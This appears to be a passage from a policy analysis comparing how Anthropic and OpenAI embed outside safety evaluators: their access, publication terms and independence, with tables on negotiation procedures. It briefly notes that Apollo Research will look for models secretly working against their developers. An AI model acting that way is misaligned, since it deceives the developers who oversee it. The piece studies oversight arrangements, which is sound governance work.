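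Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, starts in that tier.

In September, Anthropic named its first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, and the choice drew criticism. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the work directly (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is better placed to be independent because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

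Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison leaves out that bank supervisors represent an authority that can punish the bank. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop a training run.

### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce will review OpenAI's safety tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

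The evaluators will see a good deal. Depending on the task, they get unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements are still narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR, as a comparison with Apollo's terms shows:

| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
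| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for risk-assessment staff | Selected models, data and records for agreed questions |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legal advice, model design | Anything it considers technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | OpenAI chooses whom the team may speak to |
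| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge | OpenAI may redact evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. This restriction could matter most when a report would embarrass OpenAI, although Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

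Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI described METR's task as less extensive than METR had proposed. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* makes the sharpest criticism. It welcomes the work but finds that none of the four agreements covers checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a central part of the original idea. OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which has looser requirements.

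OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make employees more reluctant to speak openly to an evaluator.

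Altman has therefore only partly kept his promise. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its own, though it also withholds some things from evaluators. It is hard to say how much the exchange of pledges contributed, because OpenAI was also under pressure from the accord and the Hugging Face break-in, and California sued the company in the week it announced the agreements.

A properly conditional offer might have made the comparison easier. Anthropic could have listed the access it would give (offices, internal messages, a free choice of interviews, publication without a veto) and promised to add more once OpenAI gave the same. Outsiders could then have checked each item. The vague standard let each side decide what counted as a match, as did the EU's request for "comparable" climate targets. But a clearer offer would not have removed the fear of leaks, because a company's secrets can reach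 a rival through an evaluator even if the rival is just as open.

### Procedures for states and companies

Talks with companies have made little use of adjournments, since there is seldom a formal session to suspend. The drafting of the EU code had some features of a useful adjournment, since each round had a text, a deadline for comments and work to do before the next round. But the drafters had planned these intervals from the start and did not use them to restart stalled talks.

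OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also falls just short. The first assessment lasts six weeks and excludes published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides say they intend to hold a second one in early 2027, with broader access. This postpones the harder questions much as an adjournment would, but nothing obliges OpenAI to return to them.

The table sets these cases beside the earlier ones from talks between states.

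| Procedure | Applied to | What gives it force | How it fails | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | States | The no-deal outcome gets worse after the date | Governments postpone the date | Digital Omnibus, 2026 |
| Deadline | Companies | A regulator can act after the date | Companies comply on paper, or miss the date without penalty | Seoul frameworks, 2025; the accord's dates are still open |
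| Structured adjournment | States | A preserved text and a change in what governments get without a deal | Opponents reopen the text or block the return | Biosafety protocol (success) and shipping emissions (failure). **No full AI case found**; the EU's nine-day break in 2026 comes closest |
| Structured adjournment | Companies | A duty to return to the open questions | The company never agrees to the second phase | **No AI case found**; Transluce at OpenAI comes closest |
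| Expiring offer | States | Early members get advantages that later ones don't | The recipient expects a renewal, or resents the pressure | Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, 2015. **No AI case found** |
| Expiring offer | Companies | Latecomers lose an advantage for good | The offer stays open, so waiting is cheap | **No true AI case found**; the EU code comes closest |
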